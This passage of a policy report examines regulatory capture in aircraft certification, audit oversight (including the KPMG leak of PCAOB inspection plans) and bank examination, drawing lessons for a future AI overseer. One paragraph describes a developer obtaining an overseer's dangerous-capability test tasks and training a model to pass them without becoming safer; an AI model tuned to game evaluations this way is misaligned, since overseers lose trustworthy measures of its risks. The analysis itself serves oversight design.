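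These engineers had the competence that an overseer usually lacks, and some of them asked the right questions, but they asked colleagues at Boeing and the questions went no further. The AEC staff who doubted emergency cooling had at least written to the regulator, which was their employer.

### Pressure on the engineers, and on the FAA

In November 2016, while the MAX was going through certification, Boeing surveyed its delegated engineers. More than 520 responded, and 39 percent said they had felt undue pressure. Of those, 80 percent had felt it more than once. Among all respondents, 29 percent worried about what would happen if they reported it. The engineers mentioned heavy workloads, tight schedules and confusion between their two roles, so the 39 percent figure probably reflects much besides managers pressing engineers to approve designs. Only about a third of the unit answered, and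 the rest may have felt more pressure or less. Dennis Muilenburg, Boeing's chief executive at the time, replied that 97 percent understood how to report undue pressure, but that knowledge does little to help engineers who are afraid to report it.

The unit's structure also created conflicts of interest. The inspector general's 2021 audit found that a Boeing engineer could work on a design and then approve it for the FAA (Dowling, 2021, *FAA again under fire over MAX certification process*).

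FAA employees felt pressure too. In a survey that ended in February 2020, 56 percent of respondents in the certification service said that outside pressure, for instance from industry, interfered with safety decisions. One respondent compared meetings with Boeing to "showing up to a knife fight with Nerf weapons". Only a quarter of the invited staff responded, and people with complaints may have been more likely to do so.

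An earlier case suggests that the pressure affected decisions. During certification of Boeing's 787, an FAA engineer wanted to enclose the plane's lithium batteries in a steel container in case they caught fire. A former colleague, Michael Collins, testified that FAA managers declined to back the engineer and left the decision to Boeing's delegated unit, which judged the enclosure unnecessary. In January 2013, batteries on two 787s produced fire or smoke. The FAA grounded the fleet and then required the container. The FAA had the expertise in-house, but its managers overrode it. Investigators for the Republican-chaired Senate Commerce Committee concluded that Boeing "inappropriately influenced" the FAA's simulator tests of pilots' reactions even after the MAX crashes, when the agency was deciding whether the plane could return to service.

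The House committee's staff called the FAA's failure the result of regulatory capture. A 2021 audit by the Department of Transportation's inspector general was more restrained. It found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, that the process had let the FAA seriously misunderstand MCAS, and that Boeing's unit was not set up to ensure its engineers' independence. The committee's senior Republicans had also said in July 2020 that the FAA followed its process but relied on assumptions that needed to be reviewed, according to Air Freight News' *Ranking members Graves & Graves statement on the DOT Inspector General's Boeing* (2020). The audit's finding is in some ways more worrying, because it means the failure could happen without anyone breaking a rule.

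### The case for delegation

Without delegation, the FAA would have to hire a large share of the engineers who now do its work at the manufacturers, and it was already struggling to staff a Boeing office of 45. Those it did hire would gradually lose touch with current designs. Supporters also point to the safety record. The death rate on American commercial flights fell by 95 percent over the twenty years to 2018. American airlines had one passenger death between 2010 and 2018, when the country had more than ten million commercial flights a year.

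That record is accurate but weak evidence for the company-wide system. Pilot training, air traffic control and maintenance also affect the death rate, and many of the planes flying in those years had been certified under the older system. The count also covers only American airlines, so it would not include the Lion Air and Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashes, although the FAA had certified the plane. Boeing developed both the 787 and the MAX under company-wide authorisation, and regulators grounded both. The House committee cautions that the authorisation does not explain everything that went wrong with them.

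The MAX case does not show that delegation always fails. The committee examined only Boeing's unit, and the international panel found that the FAA did not seem to let many other manufacturers approve their own certification plans. More FAA staff might not have caught the problem, because some FAA employees knew about the redesign and did not pass the information on. The FAA seems to have needed a fairly small group of experts who understood the whole flight-control system, made the critical decisions themselves and heard directly from worried engineers at Boeing. An AI overseer that relied on developers to test their own models would need a similar group, and it could not safely delay hiring them.

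### The 2020 reforms

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. Several of its provisions respond directly to what went wrong with the MAX:

- The FAA must approve each new delegated engineer a manufacturer selects, and must provide advisers whom the engineers can contact directly.
- Manufacturers must tell the FAA about safety-critical systems, including any that can act on the flight controls without a command from the pilots.
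- The FAA may not delegate approval of a critical design feature until it has checked the assumptions about how people will respond to it.
- Managers may not interfere with delegated engineers, for example by giving them other duties that conflict with their work for the FAA.

The act also authorised money for the FAA to hire engineers and other specialists, and extended a cooling-off rule to certification staff. For two years, the rule bars a manufacturer from using a former FAA official who oversaw it as its representative before the agency.

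The penalties for interference had been small. Boeing paid a total of $1.21 million to settle two cases that included allegations of undue pressure, and the FAA pointed out that the new act allowed larger fines, according to Fierce Electronics' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*. The FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review*, an outside review of company-wide authorisations that the act ordered, found that Boeing had reorganised its unit in ways that made interference harder. But Boeing still pays the engineers, and the review found that managers could still retaliate through pay and through the rankings that decide who is furloughed first.

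The FAA accepted all 14 recommendations in the 2021 audit, but the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General still lists two as open. One is to update the rule on certifying new technology in an old design, and the other is to set clearer procedures for the FAA group that had agreed to remove MCAS from the manual.

### Handing authority back to Boeing

The FAA took over the final airworthiness checks on every 737 MAX in 2019, and on every 787 in 2022 after problems with production quality. After a panel blew off an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight in January 2024, the FAA limited MAX production to 38 planes a month. A later audit by the inspector general found weaknesses in the FAA's oversight of 737 and 787 production, according to *Duckworth Reacts to New Federal Report Detailing FAA's Boeing Oversight Failures*, from Senator Tammy Duckworth's office.

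From September 2025, Boeing and the FAA took turns issuing airworthiness certificates, a week at a time. In July 2026, the FAA said that both had been reaching similar findings and let Boeing resume certifying all its finished 737 MAX and 787 aircraft (Funk, 2026, *FAA will allow Boeing to resume certifying its planes are airworthy*). By that summer, the FAA had also raised the production limit to 47 a month.

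Alternating weeks was a sensible and rare test because it let the regulator compare a company's checks with its own on planes from the same production lines. The result shows that Boeing's staff can do the job properly under close watch, but because Boeing knew the FAA was comparing the checks, it is weaker evidence of how they will do the job in a busy month a few years from now. The test also covered only the check on each finished plane, whereas the fatal mistakes with MCAS were made in approving the design. The FAA's administrator, Bryan Bedford, said that government inspectors would now spend more of their time looking for defects earlier in production. In October 2026, after years of delay, the agency certified the design of the largest version, the MAX 10, and the certification triggered new safety requirements for the rest of the MAX fleet (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX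 10*).

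## Company audits: a regulator built from former auditors

Boeing's delegated engineers at least acted for a government agency, whereas American audit firms mostly checked one another until 2002. These firms examine companies' accounts and tell investors whether the accounts are reliable. A five-member Public Oversight Board had supervised the firms' peer reviews since 1977. It had no legal powers, relied on the firms to cooperate and got most of its money from the profession, according to the SEC Historical Society's *Auditing the Auditors*. The large audit firms and their trade body sponsored that history, so it may favor them, but it quotes many of the people involved.

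The system looked much like INPO's peer reviews of nuclear plants, but audit firms competed for clients, and no regulator comparable to the NRC inspected their work.

In December 2001 the energy company Enron went bankrupt, six weeks after announcing it would restate $1 billion of earnings. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned more from consulting and other services for Enron than from auditing it. A jury convicted Andersen of obstructing justice after it shredded Enron documents, and the firm collapsed. The Supreme Court overturned the verdict three years later. In June 2002 the telephone company WorldCom admitted overstating its earnings by more than $3.8 billion, and within weeks the Senate passed a reform bill 97 to 0.

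The *Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002* created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a private non-profit body with legal powers to inspect and discipline the firms that audit listed companies. Firms must register with it before they can do these audits, much as some proposals would license AI auditors. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, appoints the PCAOB's five board members and approves its rules and budget.

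### Exactly two accountants

Two of the five board members must be, or have been, certified public accountants, and the other three must never have been. The rule guarantees the board some expertise while keeping accountants in the minority. An accountant who chairs the board must not have practised for at least five years before joining it. All five members work full time and may take no money from an audit firm except fixed retirement payments. That exception would not help most former employees of AI developers, because the value of their shares, unlike a fixed pension, depends on how well the company does.

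The limit depends on a professional qualification, which is a crude measure of closeness to the industry. Daniel Goelzer, a securities lawyer who had worked briefly as an accountant before law school, took one of the first two accountants' seats. The other went to Charles Niemeier, the chief accountant in the SEC's enforcement division, who had worked at Ernst & Young and Andersen, according to Accounting Today's *Niemeier reappointed to PCAOB* (2003). A lawyer without the qualification would not have counted towards the limit, even after a career defending audit firms. AI developers' staff have no equivalent licence, so a similar rule for an AI overseer would have to define insiders by their past employers or their shareholdings.

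The limit also did not prevent a fiasco over the first chairman, because an outsider can have awkward ties too. The SEC voted to appoint William Webster, a former judge who had run both the FBI and the CIA. Days later the New York Times reported that he had chaired the audit committee of a small company facing fraud charges. Webster resigned within three weeks of the vote, as did the SEC's chairman and its chief accountant, although an investigation later cleared Webster of wrongdoing. The GAO, which audits for Congress, found that the SEC had not systematically vetted the board's members before appointing them.

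### Who pays, and how much

The PCAOB gets most of its money from a levy on listed companies and brokers. Audit firms pay only the cost of processing their registrations and annual reports. The levy on listed companies depends on their market value. In 2003 about 62 percent of those charged owed $1,000 or less, while the largest 1,000 owed about 87 percent of the total. The PCAOB started with a $20 million loan from the Treasury and repaid it within a year.

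The PCAOB gains nothing by fining a firm, because the money goes to scholarships for accounting students. An AI overseer could easily copy this arrangement, but the PCAOB's levy on companies would be harder to copy. The PCAOB can spread its costs over thousands of companies that it does not inspect, whereas a levy on frontier developers would fall on the few companies being overseen.

The act also lets the PCAOB match private-sector pay instead of following the civil service scale. The chairman's first salary was $560,000 and each other member's was $452,000, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Big Four Top Accounting Watchdog's List*. High salaries later caused friction with the SEC. Board members replied that they needed to pay well to attract people who could hold their own against the firms.

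### Where the inspectors came from

The PCAOB opened on 6 January 2003 with four board members and four staff, and moved into offices that Andersen had just left. Niemeier found it far easier to attract lawyers, who liked the idea of writing new rules, than accountants, who hesitated to join a body with no history.

George Diacont, who had spent 24 years at the SEC, ran the PCAOB's inspections. According to the SEC Historical Society, he designed them with two deputies and three consultants who had all been partners at the largest audit firms. They looked for inspectors with at least nine to twelve years of auditing experience. One of the deputies, Chris Mandaleris, said they needed people who had "walked in the shoes of an auditor". The PCAOB opened regional offices so that recruits would not have to move to Washington.

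By September 2003 the PCAOB had 84 professional staff and about 21 inspectors, its new chairman, William McDonough, told the Senate (McDonough, 2003, *Testimony Concerning the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board*). He had previously run the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. The PCAOB's *Board Approves 2004 Budget* projected close to 100 more inspectors for 2004.

Congress had limited the number of insiders on the PCAOB's board but not on its staff, and the PCAOB could hardly have begun inspections in its first year without hiring former auditors. It also had many more qualified people to choose from than an AI overseer has today, because auditing was an established profession and Andersen's collapse had left some experienced auditors looking for work.

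The board did keep one important job away from the profession by deciding to write audit standards itself. The act allowed it to adopt standards written by accountants' own organisations, and the main one wanted to continue writing them. Goelzer told the SEC Historical Society that the members did not want to seem to be ceding authority to the profession they regulated.

### How an inspection works

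The PCAOB inspects a firm every year if it audits more than 100 listed companies, and at least every three years if it audits fewer. Inspectors choose a sample of finished audits, request the working papers and question the auditors. They judge whether the auditors followed the standards. They also examine how the firm is run, including what its leaders tell staff and which behaviour it rewards with pay and promotion. These matters can show whether partners do better by challenging clients or by pleasing them, but the old peer reviews had not traditionally covered them.

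The first inspections, in 2003, covered four audits at each of the four largest firms, Deloitte, Ernst & Young, KPMG and PwC. The firms agreed to take part before the law required it. In the PCAOB's *Board Releases Reports on 2003 Limited Inspections of Big Four Accounting Firms*, McDonough said that nothing in the findings had shaken the board's belief that the firms were capable of the highest quality auditing.

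Each inspection report has a public part, which describes faulty audits without naming the clients, and a confidential part on weaknesses in the firm's quality controls. The PCAOB publishes the criticisms in the confidential part only if the firm fails to fix the weaknesses within 12 months. Senator Mike Enzi, the only accountant in the Senate, won this partial secrecy while carrying proposals between the firms and the bill's authors.

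The arrangement gives firms a good reason to fix weaknesses, but investors may not learn about a serious one for years, if ever. The PCAOB first published such criticisms of one of the four largest firms, Deloitte, in October 2011, and by 2014 it had done so for all four.

Inspectors see only a small share of a firm's audits. The sample is a fair test of the rest only if the firm does not learn too early which audits the inspectors will choose.

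### The KPMG leak

PCAOB inspectors found deficiencies in nearly half of the KPMG audits they examined in 2013. The firm then recruited Brian Sweet, an associate director at the PCAOB who had worked on the team inspecting KPMG, according to SEC Actions' *KPMG Pays $50 Million to Settle PCAOB Case with SEC*. The SEC's *Six Accountants Charged with Using Leaked Confidential PCAOB Data* (2018) alleges that Sweet downloaded confidential files before he left in 2015. After he arrived at KPMG, he told his supervisors which of its audits the PCAOB planned to inspect that year.

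| Person | Position | What the SEC alleged | Criminal case, before the reversals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brian Sweet | PCAOB supervisor, then KPMG | Took files with him and obtained more from Holder | Pleaded guilty |
| Cynthia Holder | PCAOB inspector, then KPMG | Gave Sweet access to files, then received leaks from Wada | Pleaded guilty |
| Jeffrey Wada | PCAOB employee seeking a job at KPMG | Told Holder about planned inspections | Convicted by a jury |
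| David Middendorf | KPMG's head of audit quality | Encouraged Sweet to share the information and told others to hide it | Convicted by a jury |
| Thomas Whittle | KPMG partner in charge of inspections | Did the same as Middendorf | Pleaded guilty |
| David Britt | Co-leader of KPMG's banking group | Encouraged Sweet and helped review working papers | Pleaded guilty |

The SEC alleged that the KPMG group reviewed the working papers for at least seven bank audits they expected the PCAOB to inspect. KPMG staff revised some papers after the firm had issued its audit reports, so inspectors would have seen better work than the auditors had done. The scheme lasted until February 2017. KPMG said it had learned of the leak from someone inside the firm, which suggests that the PCAOB's controls had missed it for nearly two years.

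On 17 June 2019 KPMG agreed to pay $50 million, admitted the facts and agreed to have an independent consultant review its ethics controls. The SEC's *KPMG Paying $50 Million Penalty for Illicit Use of PCAOB Data* (2019) also describes cheating on internal training exams. Auditors shared answers, and some changed a number in a web link to lower the pass mark, at times passing with less than a quarter of their answers correct. Some of the exams covered training that the SEC had ordered after earlier audit failures.

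In April 2022 the PCAOB also fined KPMG's former head of audit, Scott Marcello, $100,000 for poor supervision. The PCAOB (2022) called this its largest penalty on an individual in a settled case.

### Why the convictions did not last

Prosecutors had relied mainly on the wire fraud law, which requires that the victim be deprived of money or property. In 2022 a federal appeals court ruled in another case that advance information about a regulator's plans was not government property. Law360's *2nd Circ Drops Fraud Charges Against Ex KPMG Exec* reports that prosecutors then conceded they had not proved that the PCAOB's information was property, because it had value only in the "exercise of regulatory power".

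In December 2023 the appeals court sent Middendorf's and Wada's cases back for dismissal (King & Spalding, 2023, *Second Circuit Remands Appeals of Former PCAOB Inspection Leader*). By March 2024 the trial court had thrown out the other four convictions. Holder had already served eight months in prison, according to Bloomberg Law's *One-time PCAOB, KPMG Exec Gets Her Fraud Convictions Thrown Out* (2024). These rulings concerned the fraud law and did not undo KPMG's settlement with the SEC.

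An AI overseer would hold similar secrets, such as the tasks it planned to use in testing a model for dangerous abilities. A developer that obtained those tasks could train its model to do well on them without making it any safer. Legislators who want to punish such a leak should probably create a specific offence, because general fraud law may not cover it. The need is greater if they set up a private body like the PCAOB, whose employees are not federal officials. That status allows higher pay but also leaves them outside the criminal conflict-of-interest laws that apply to government staff.

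### What held and what failed

The SEC did not accuse any member of the PCAOB's board, and the limit on accountants remained in force throughout. This is only weak evidence that the limit worked, because the limit controls who sits on the board and makes decisions, and the leak came from people below the board who had access to the files.

The PCAOB failed most clearly in controlling staff who were leaving, or hoped to leave, for a firm under inspection. Sweet could still download files about KPMG while he was preparing to join it. The act bars former board members from practising before the PCAOB for a year and lets the PCAOB set a similar bar of up to a year for former staff. The act does not stop an inspector from joining a firm they have just inspected. Congress amended it in December 2022 but did not change this.

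A long cooling-off period would have stopped Sweet and Holder from moving straight to KPMG, but it would also have deterred some recruits. It would not have stopped Wada, who leaked while he was still at the PCAOB. Tighter control of files would deter far fewer recruits. The PCAOB could limit inspectors to the files they needed, record who opened them and cut off access as soon as someone began job talks with a firm. The records would matter most, since a person who intends to leak is unlikely to report job talks. None of these measures would show whether the hope of a job makes inspectors more lenient, a subtler effect that researchers have looked for among bank examiners.

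### Too lenient, then too strict

Critics have long accused the PCAOB of punishing too little. In 2019 the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, counted 808 cases in which inspectors had found seriously defective audits by the four largest American firms. A defective audit means that the auditor had too little evidence to vouch for the company's accounts, not necessarily that the accounts were wrong. The PCAOB had brought only 18 enforcement cases against those firms or their staff, and had fined the firms a total of $6.5 million since it opened.

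The PCAOB has usually answered that inspections are meant to make firms improve, and that penalties are only one way to do this. It also objects that the act keeps disciplinary charges confidential until a firm has exhausted its appeals to the SEC, which gives firms a reason to fight for years. Under Erica Williams, who became chair in 2022, the PCAOB imposed much larger fines, including $25 million in 2024 against KPMG's Dutch firm over cheating on exams.

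By then many auditors and Republican politicians thought the PCAOB had become too aggressive. In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted to abolish it and give its work to the SEC. The proposal was part of a budget bill and failed in the Senate because it broke the rules for such bills. Williams left in July at the request of the SEC's new chairman, Paul Atkins. The SEC later chose Demetrios Logothetis, a former Ernst & Young partner, to lead the PCAOB.

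In June 2026 Logothetis outlined plans to overhaul inspections and a new standard for firms' quality controls (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB chair plans to overhaul inspections*). In August the PCAOB was preparing to close the office that represented investors' interests (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*). It has since approved a strategy for 2026 to 2030 and a 2027 budget of $350 million (Umesh, 2026, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*), down from about $400 million in 2025.

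These changes might make inspections better or only more lenient, and the limit on accountants does little to determine which. The three members who have never worked as accountants can vote for lighter inspections as easily as the other two. The SEC picks all five members, and since a Supreme Court ruling in 2010 it has not needed to show good cause to remove them.

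## Bank examiners, and what studies of job moves found

PCAOB inspectors visit an audit firm, check a sample of its work and leave. The agencies that supervise the largest American banks instead keep teams of examiners in the banks' offices. Anthropic has compared its embedded evaluators to this arrangement. Few kinds of oversight are as well documented. One examiner secretly recorded her colleagues for months, and economists have followed the careers of tens of thousands of bank regulators in and out of the industry.

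### Examiners who work inside the bank

Three federal agencies supervise banks. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises national banks. The Federal Reserve supervises some state-chartered banks and the companies that own banks. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) supervises most other state-chartered banks. State regulators also examine the state-chartered banks.

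OCC examiners at a large bank stay there all year, according to *Risk-Focused Bank Examinations*, an early GAO study. They read management reports, meet the bank's key officials, decide which areas need a closer look and record their reasons. They also test the bank's own systems for controlling risk. They report to a deputy comptroller who works in Washington, away from the bankers.

The Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which supervises several of the biggest banks, once stationed mainly generalists in them. These "relationship managers" called in a specialist when a subject needed an in-depth review. Around 2011, the news organisation ProPublica reported, the New York Fed stationed the specialists in the banks too and gave each an open mandate to examine one kind of risk continuously. Each specialist then had two bosses, one in the same field and one who ran the whole team at the bank.

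Bank examiners have legal powers that INPO's reviewers lack. Banks must give examiners the information they ask for. For over a decade, examiners' main tool has been the "matter requiring attention", a confidential order to fix a problem or face possible enforcement action. Examiners also give each bank a confidential grade, and a poor grade can lead to penalties or limits on the bank's business, according to the Miami Herald's *Factbox-How Trump's bank regulators are paring back supervision* (2026).

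### Rotation and the one-year bar

The Federal Reserve and the OCC move the lead examiners of large banks every five years, two years sooner than the NRC moves its inspectors. The FDIC has no such requirement, according to American Banker's *FDIC should rotate bank examiners to prevent 'capture'*.

A 2004 federal law also stops senior examiners from going straight to work for a bank they supervised. Anyone who served as a bank's senior examiner for at least two of their last twelve months in the job may not take pay from that bank for a year after leaving, whether as an employee, officer, director or consultant. An examiner who breaks the rule can be fined up to $250,000, banned from the whole industry for up to five years, or both.

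The Federal Reserve's *Revised Special Post-Employment Restriction for Senior Examiners* (2021) defines a senior examiner narrowly, as someone who has broad, lead responsibility for a single bank and spends more than 70 percent of their time on it. The rule leaves out anyone who works full time on one bank without a lead role, and anyone who leads at several unrelated banks. At the largest banks it covers only the head of each team and the deputy. A specialist could therefore examine one of these banks for three years and take a job there the following week. The Federal Reserve (2016) had estimated that a wider definition would raise the number of examiners covered from about 100 to about 250.

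The bar also applies only to the bank the examiner supervised and its affiliates. Even a senior examiner can join a rival bank at once, so the rule probably does little to limit most examiners' job options.

Another safeguard covers far more people. When any examiner joins a bank they examined in their last year on the job, the Federal Reserve must review the examiner's working papers, normally within 60 days. Staff who had no part in the examination check whether the examiner skipped important steps, or dropped a criticism without good reason, to improve their chances of a job. Such a check might have helped the PCAOB when Sweet left for KPMG. The review deters hardly anyone from applying to be an examiner, because it does not delay their next job. But it can only catch problems recorded in the papers, and an examiner who decides not to pursue a suspicion may never write it down.

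### The Beim report

In spring 2009 William Dudley, the president of the New York Fed, asked David Beim, a Columbia University finance professor and former banker, to find out why the New York Fed had failed to see the financial crisis coming. Beim had advised it on examinations in 1997, and he later told the Senate that the 1997 study had changed how it conducted them (Beim 2014). For the 2009 study he had eight senior staff to help him and permission to ask anyone anything, on the understanding that the results would stay secret.

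Beim and his team interviewed dozens of employees. Their 27-page report described examiners who were afraid to contradict their bosses, and managers who insisted on consensus and sent findings through so many layers of review that the findings were heavily weakened. Some interviewees believed that supervisors had shown "excessive deference to banks". Risk specialists complained that the relationship managers tried to control access to their banks. One supervisor said of a new posting, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in." Senior officials asked Beim to remove the remark, and he refused.

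Beim told ProPublica that the New York Fed's staff had noticed risks building up before the crisis and had given long presentations about them, but that none of the meetings ended with a decision to act. The AEC and the FAA also had employees who understood the danger.

Beim thought some of the deference came from an ordinary wish to get on with people the examiners saw every day. That fits Kwak's account of cultural capture better than the theory that examiners wanted jobs at the banks. He recommended hiring experts who would ask awkward questions, even at the risk of "disruptive personalities", and grading employees on their willingness to contradict the boss. Dudley thanked him, and Beim says he heard nothing more. The report received almost no attention when a commission investigating the crisis published it in 2011.

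Interviews after a disaster are an imperfect guide to its causes, because people looking for explanations tend to blame their colleagues. They cannot show that a less deferential New York Fed would have prevented any of it. Still, the employees spoke confidentially about their own institution and had little to gain by making it look worse than it was.

### Carmen Segarra's recordings

Carmen Segarra looked like the kind of recruit Beim had in mind. She was a lawyer with more than 13 years in compliance, the work of keeping a bank within the rules, and had worked at Citigroup, MBNA and Société Générale. The New York Fed hired her in October 2011, placed her at Goldman Sachs and fired her after seven months. By then she had secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings. ProPublica and the radio programme This American Life reported on the recordings in 2014.

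One set of recordings concerns a deal between Goldman and the Spanish bank Santander. Goldman told the examiners about it on a Friday afternoon in January 2012, and it closed that Sunday. Santander would pay Goldman a fee to hold some shares for a few years, which would reduce the capital Santander needed and make the Spanish bank look healthier. Michael Silva, who led the New York Fed's team at Goldman, called the deal "legal but shady". Segarra found a clause that seemed to require Goldman to obtain the New York Fed's "no objection". When the team raised it, a Goldman executive replied that the clause was there for Goldman's benefit, and the examiners did not pursue the point.

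Afterwards one examiner worried that pressing too hard might discourage Goldman from disclosing such deals in future. The worry had some basis, because examiners depend partly on what a bank volunteers. The law obliges a bank to answer questions, but examiners cannot ask about a deal they have never heard of. The team discussed sending a letter of concern that would not oblige Goldman to do anything. It is not clear from the recordings whether anyone sent it.

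The dispute before Segarra's dismissal was about whether Goldman had a firm-wide policy on conflicts of interest. She spent nearly seven months on the question and concluded that it had none. A Goldman executive had told examiners that "there is no one policy per se". According to Segarra and another examiner, specialists from other banks' teams agreed with her in April. Then a colleague pointed out that Goldman's published code of conduct had a section on conflicts. Silva spent much of a 40-minute meeting trying to get Segarra to say that Goldman had at least the basic pieces of a policy. She refused, but said she would accept being overruled by her superiors once she had submitted her findings. Silva fired her a week later.

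The New York Fed says it fired her solely for her performance and rejects the allegations about its supervision. Goldman called her conclusion "just plain wrong" and pointed out that she had applied to work there without success. A judge dismissed her lawsuit without ruling on the merits. Some colleagues found her abrasive, and she interrupts people in the recordings. But two compliance experts who had been bank examiners told ProPublica that the code did not meet the Federal Reserve's guidance, and Goldman changed its policy on conflicts after the story came out.

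These recordings come from one party to the dispute and do not show who was right about the policy. They are better evidence of how the New York Fed treated disagreement almost three years after Beim's report. Segarra's manager praised her work but advised her to be less "conclusory" and to say "definitely" only when others agreed.

Segarra, who had come from the banks, was stricter than Silva, who had worked at the New York Fed since 1992. She was strict partly because she could compare Goldman with her previous employers. Silva also disliked the Santander deal, and he told colleagues that the New York Fed's top lawyer had "reined me in" for fear of claiming powers the Fed did not have. But a team made up entirely of career officials might well have had less to compare Goldman with.

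### What later audits found

Official auditors have since examined the safeguards at all three agencies. In 2017 the GAO found that the Federal Reserve had not finished its general framework for managing risks to its supervision, including capture, according to the Center for Regulatory Effectiveness' *GAO*. The Federal Reserve's inspector general found that the regional Reserve Banks differed in how they decided who counted as a senior examiner (Federal Reserve OIG, 2020). The Federal Reserve's 2021 letter supplied a common definition.

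The OCC did better in some respects. It had formally declared capture a risk to the whole agency, and it had other staff review findings before sending them to the bank. But its examiners did not have to record important conversations with bankers, and its policy was to delete drafts, according to the GAO's *Big Bank Regulators at Risk of Influence* (2019). Without the drafts, an outsider can't tell whether a manager softened a finding. There might be no record of the argument over Goldman's policy if Segarra had not bought a recorder.

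The GAO found in 2020 that nobody at the FDIC was collecting information on where departing examiners went, according to RegReport's *Report outlines risks of ‘regulatory capture’* (2020). The FDIC therefore could not reliably tell whose working papers to review. After several banks failed in 2023, the GAO recommended that the FDIC also adopt rotation, and it was still pressing the agency to do so in June 2026.

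These audits check whether a rule exists and whether people follow it. They cannot establish whether examiners are lenient, and examiners working under good procedures might still show the deference Beim described.

The OCC once considered a more drastic remedy, moving its examiners out of the large banks' offices, but it dropped the plan in 2017, according to American Banker's *Fed faulted for failing to do more to prevent regulatory capture*. *OCC's Gould limiting examiner time at banks* (Sanneh, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the head of the OCC, Jonathan Gould, limited how many days examiners may spend at the banks they oversee, but as part of an effort to narrow supervision. Spending fewer days at the banks may mean that examiners form fewer friendships there, but it also means that they see less.

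Other recent changes also limit supervision. Examiners may now issue a "matter requiring attention" only for a material financial risk. For anything else, they can make only an "observation", which the bank is free to ignore. Segarra's finding about a missing policy would probably have been an observation. The Federal Reserve has told examiners to rely on a bank's internal auditors, if they are good enough, to judge whether the bank has fixed a problem, much as the FAA relied on Boeing's engineers. It also planned to cut its central supervision staff from an authorised 500 to about 350, ABA Banking Journal (2025) reported. The regulators say that examiners had become preoccupied with paperwork, while critics say that weak controls often lead to financial losses later. Rules about rotation and job moves do not address this dispute, because the agencies' own leaders made the changes.

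### Two theories about the next job

Economists have tried to measure the part of the problem the one-year bar is meant to solve. An official who expects to move to industry wants to become more valuable to employers there, and there are two main theories about how this affects their work.

One theory is that officials go easy on companies that might hire them. Researchers call this rent seeking, or a quid pro quo. It can happen without an explicit promise, since officials can see which former colleagues got good jobs. The other theory is that employers pay for skill, so an ambitious official learns the rules thoroughly, takes on difficult cases and wins them. Researchers call this the human capital hypothesis, and a closely related theory in banking is called regulatory schooling.

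The theories make different predictions. If officials are trading favours, they should be most lenient with likely employers, especially when those employers are hiring. If they are showing skill, those who later leave should be stricter than those who stay. But one person could do both, by being tough in general and lenient with the company they hope to join. Strictness is also not always in the public interest, because an official who plans to sell their knowledge of the rules gains from rules that are hard to understand.

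### Patent examiners and securities lawyers

The clearest evidence of favouritism comes from the US patent office. Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, found in detailed records of its decisions that examiners granted significantly more patents to the companies that later hired them. The effect was strongest in years when companies were hiring examiners and shrank in recessions.

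An examiner might understand or admire one company's inventions, and for that innocent reason both approve more of them and want to work there. To test this explanation, Tabakovic and Wollmann looked at other companies near the eventual employer. People choose jobs partly by location, so an examiner hoping to move to a particular city has reason to please several companies there. Admiration for one company's work could hardly explain leniency towards its neighbours. Yet examiners extended much of the same leniency to these neighbours, which never hired them, as Tabakovic and Wollmann explain in a summary for the Cato Institute.

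The extra patents were also worse, with broader claims and fewer citations from later patents. This suggests that the examiners had lowered their standards rather than merely spotting good inventions early. The main doubt is how far the result applies to other agencies. Patent examiners make many separate decisions, each worth something to a particular applicant, so they have more chances to do a favour than bank examiners, whose findings pass through a team and several layers of review.

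Lawyers at the SEC seem to behave quite differently. *The revolving door and the SEC's enforcement outcomes* (deHaan, Kedia and colleagues, 2015) studied trial lawyers in the agency's enforcement division. An early version covered 336 lawyers and civil suits from 1990 to 2007. Lawyers who later joined firms that defend clients against the SEC had tended to be more aggressive. They were more likely to refer a case to the Justice Department or name a chief executive as a defendant, according to Treasury & Risk's *SEC's Revolving Door Poses No Great Problem* (2012).

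The study covers only cases that reached court. Michael Smallberg of the Project On Government Oversight told The New York Times that his group had found contacts between current and former SEC staff long before that stage. A lawyer who wanted to do a favour would probably do it early, by letting an investigation lapse, which would keep it out of the data. Another difficulty, which Hayes (2015) discusses in *Discussion of “The revolving door and the SEC’s enforcement outcomes”*, is measuring an incentive that nobody can observe. The job a lawyer eventually took is only a rough guide to the one they had been hoping for. Cox and Thomas (2019), in *Revolving Elites*, still considered the research on SEC staff inconclusive.

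The findings on patents and securities may not conflict. A patent examiner who leaves for industry often joins a company whose applications they have judged. The SEC lawyers joined law firms, which earn their fees defending the companies the SEC sues. Being hard on a defendant need not offend such a firm, and it shows the lawyer's skill. The most important factor may be whether officials are judging their future employer. An AI overseer would be closer to the patent office in this respect, because the natural next employers of its technical staff are the few developers whose models they test.

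### Evidence from banks

Nobody seems to have tested bank examiners in the way Tabakovic and Wollmann tested patent examiners. In the largest study, *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (2014), Lucca, Seru and Trebbi collected the career histories of more than 35,000 current and former bank regulators from CVs on a professional networking site. They compared when people moved in and out of regulation with enforcement actions in each state.

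Lucca and colleagues found that more people left bank regulation during periods of intense enforcement, and even more joined it. If regulators were trading leniency for jobs, banks should instead hire more of them where and when enforcement is weak. They concluded that the pattern fits regulatory schooling, not a quid pro quo, since knowledge of the rules is most useful to banks when enforcement is strict.

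This evidence is indirect because the study tracks flows of people in whole states and cannot show how any examiner treated the bank that later hired them. A few examiners could be doing favours without changing the totals. The study also includes only people who put their CVs online, who may be more interested in changing jobs than their colleagues.

Chicago Booth's *How “Revolving Doors” between Banks and Regulators Could Improve Oversight* reports that 88 percent of people who started work in regulation in 1988 were still there three years later, compared with 64 percent of those who started in 2008. The best educated tended to leave soonest. Lucca and his co-authors warn that restricting moves to industry could make it even harder to attract and keep able people.

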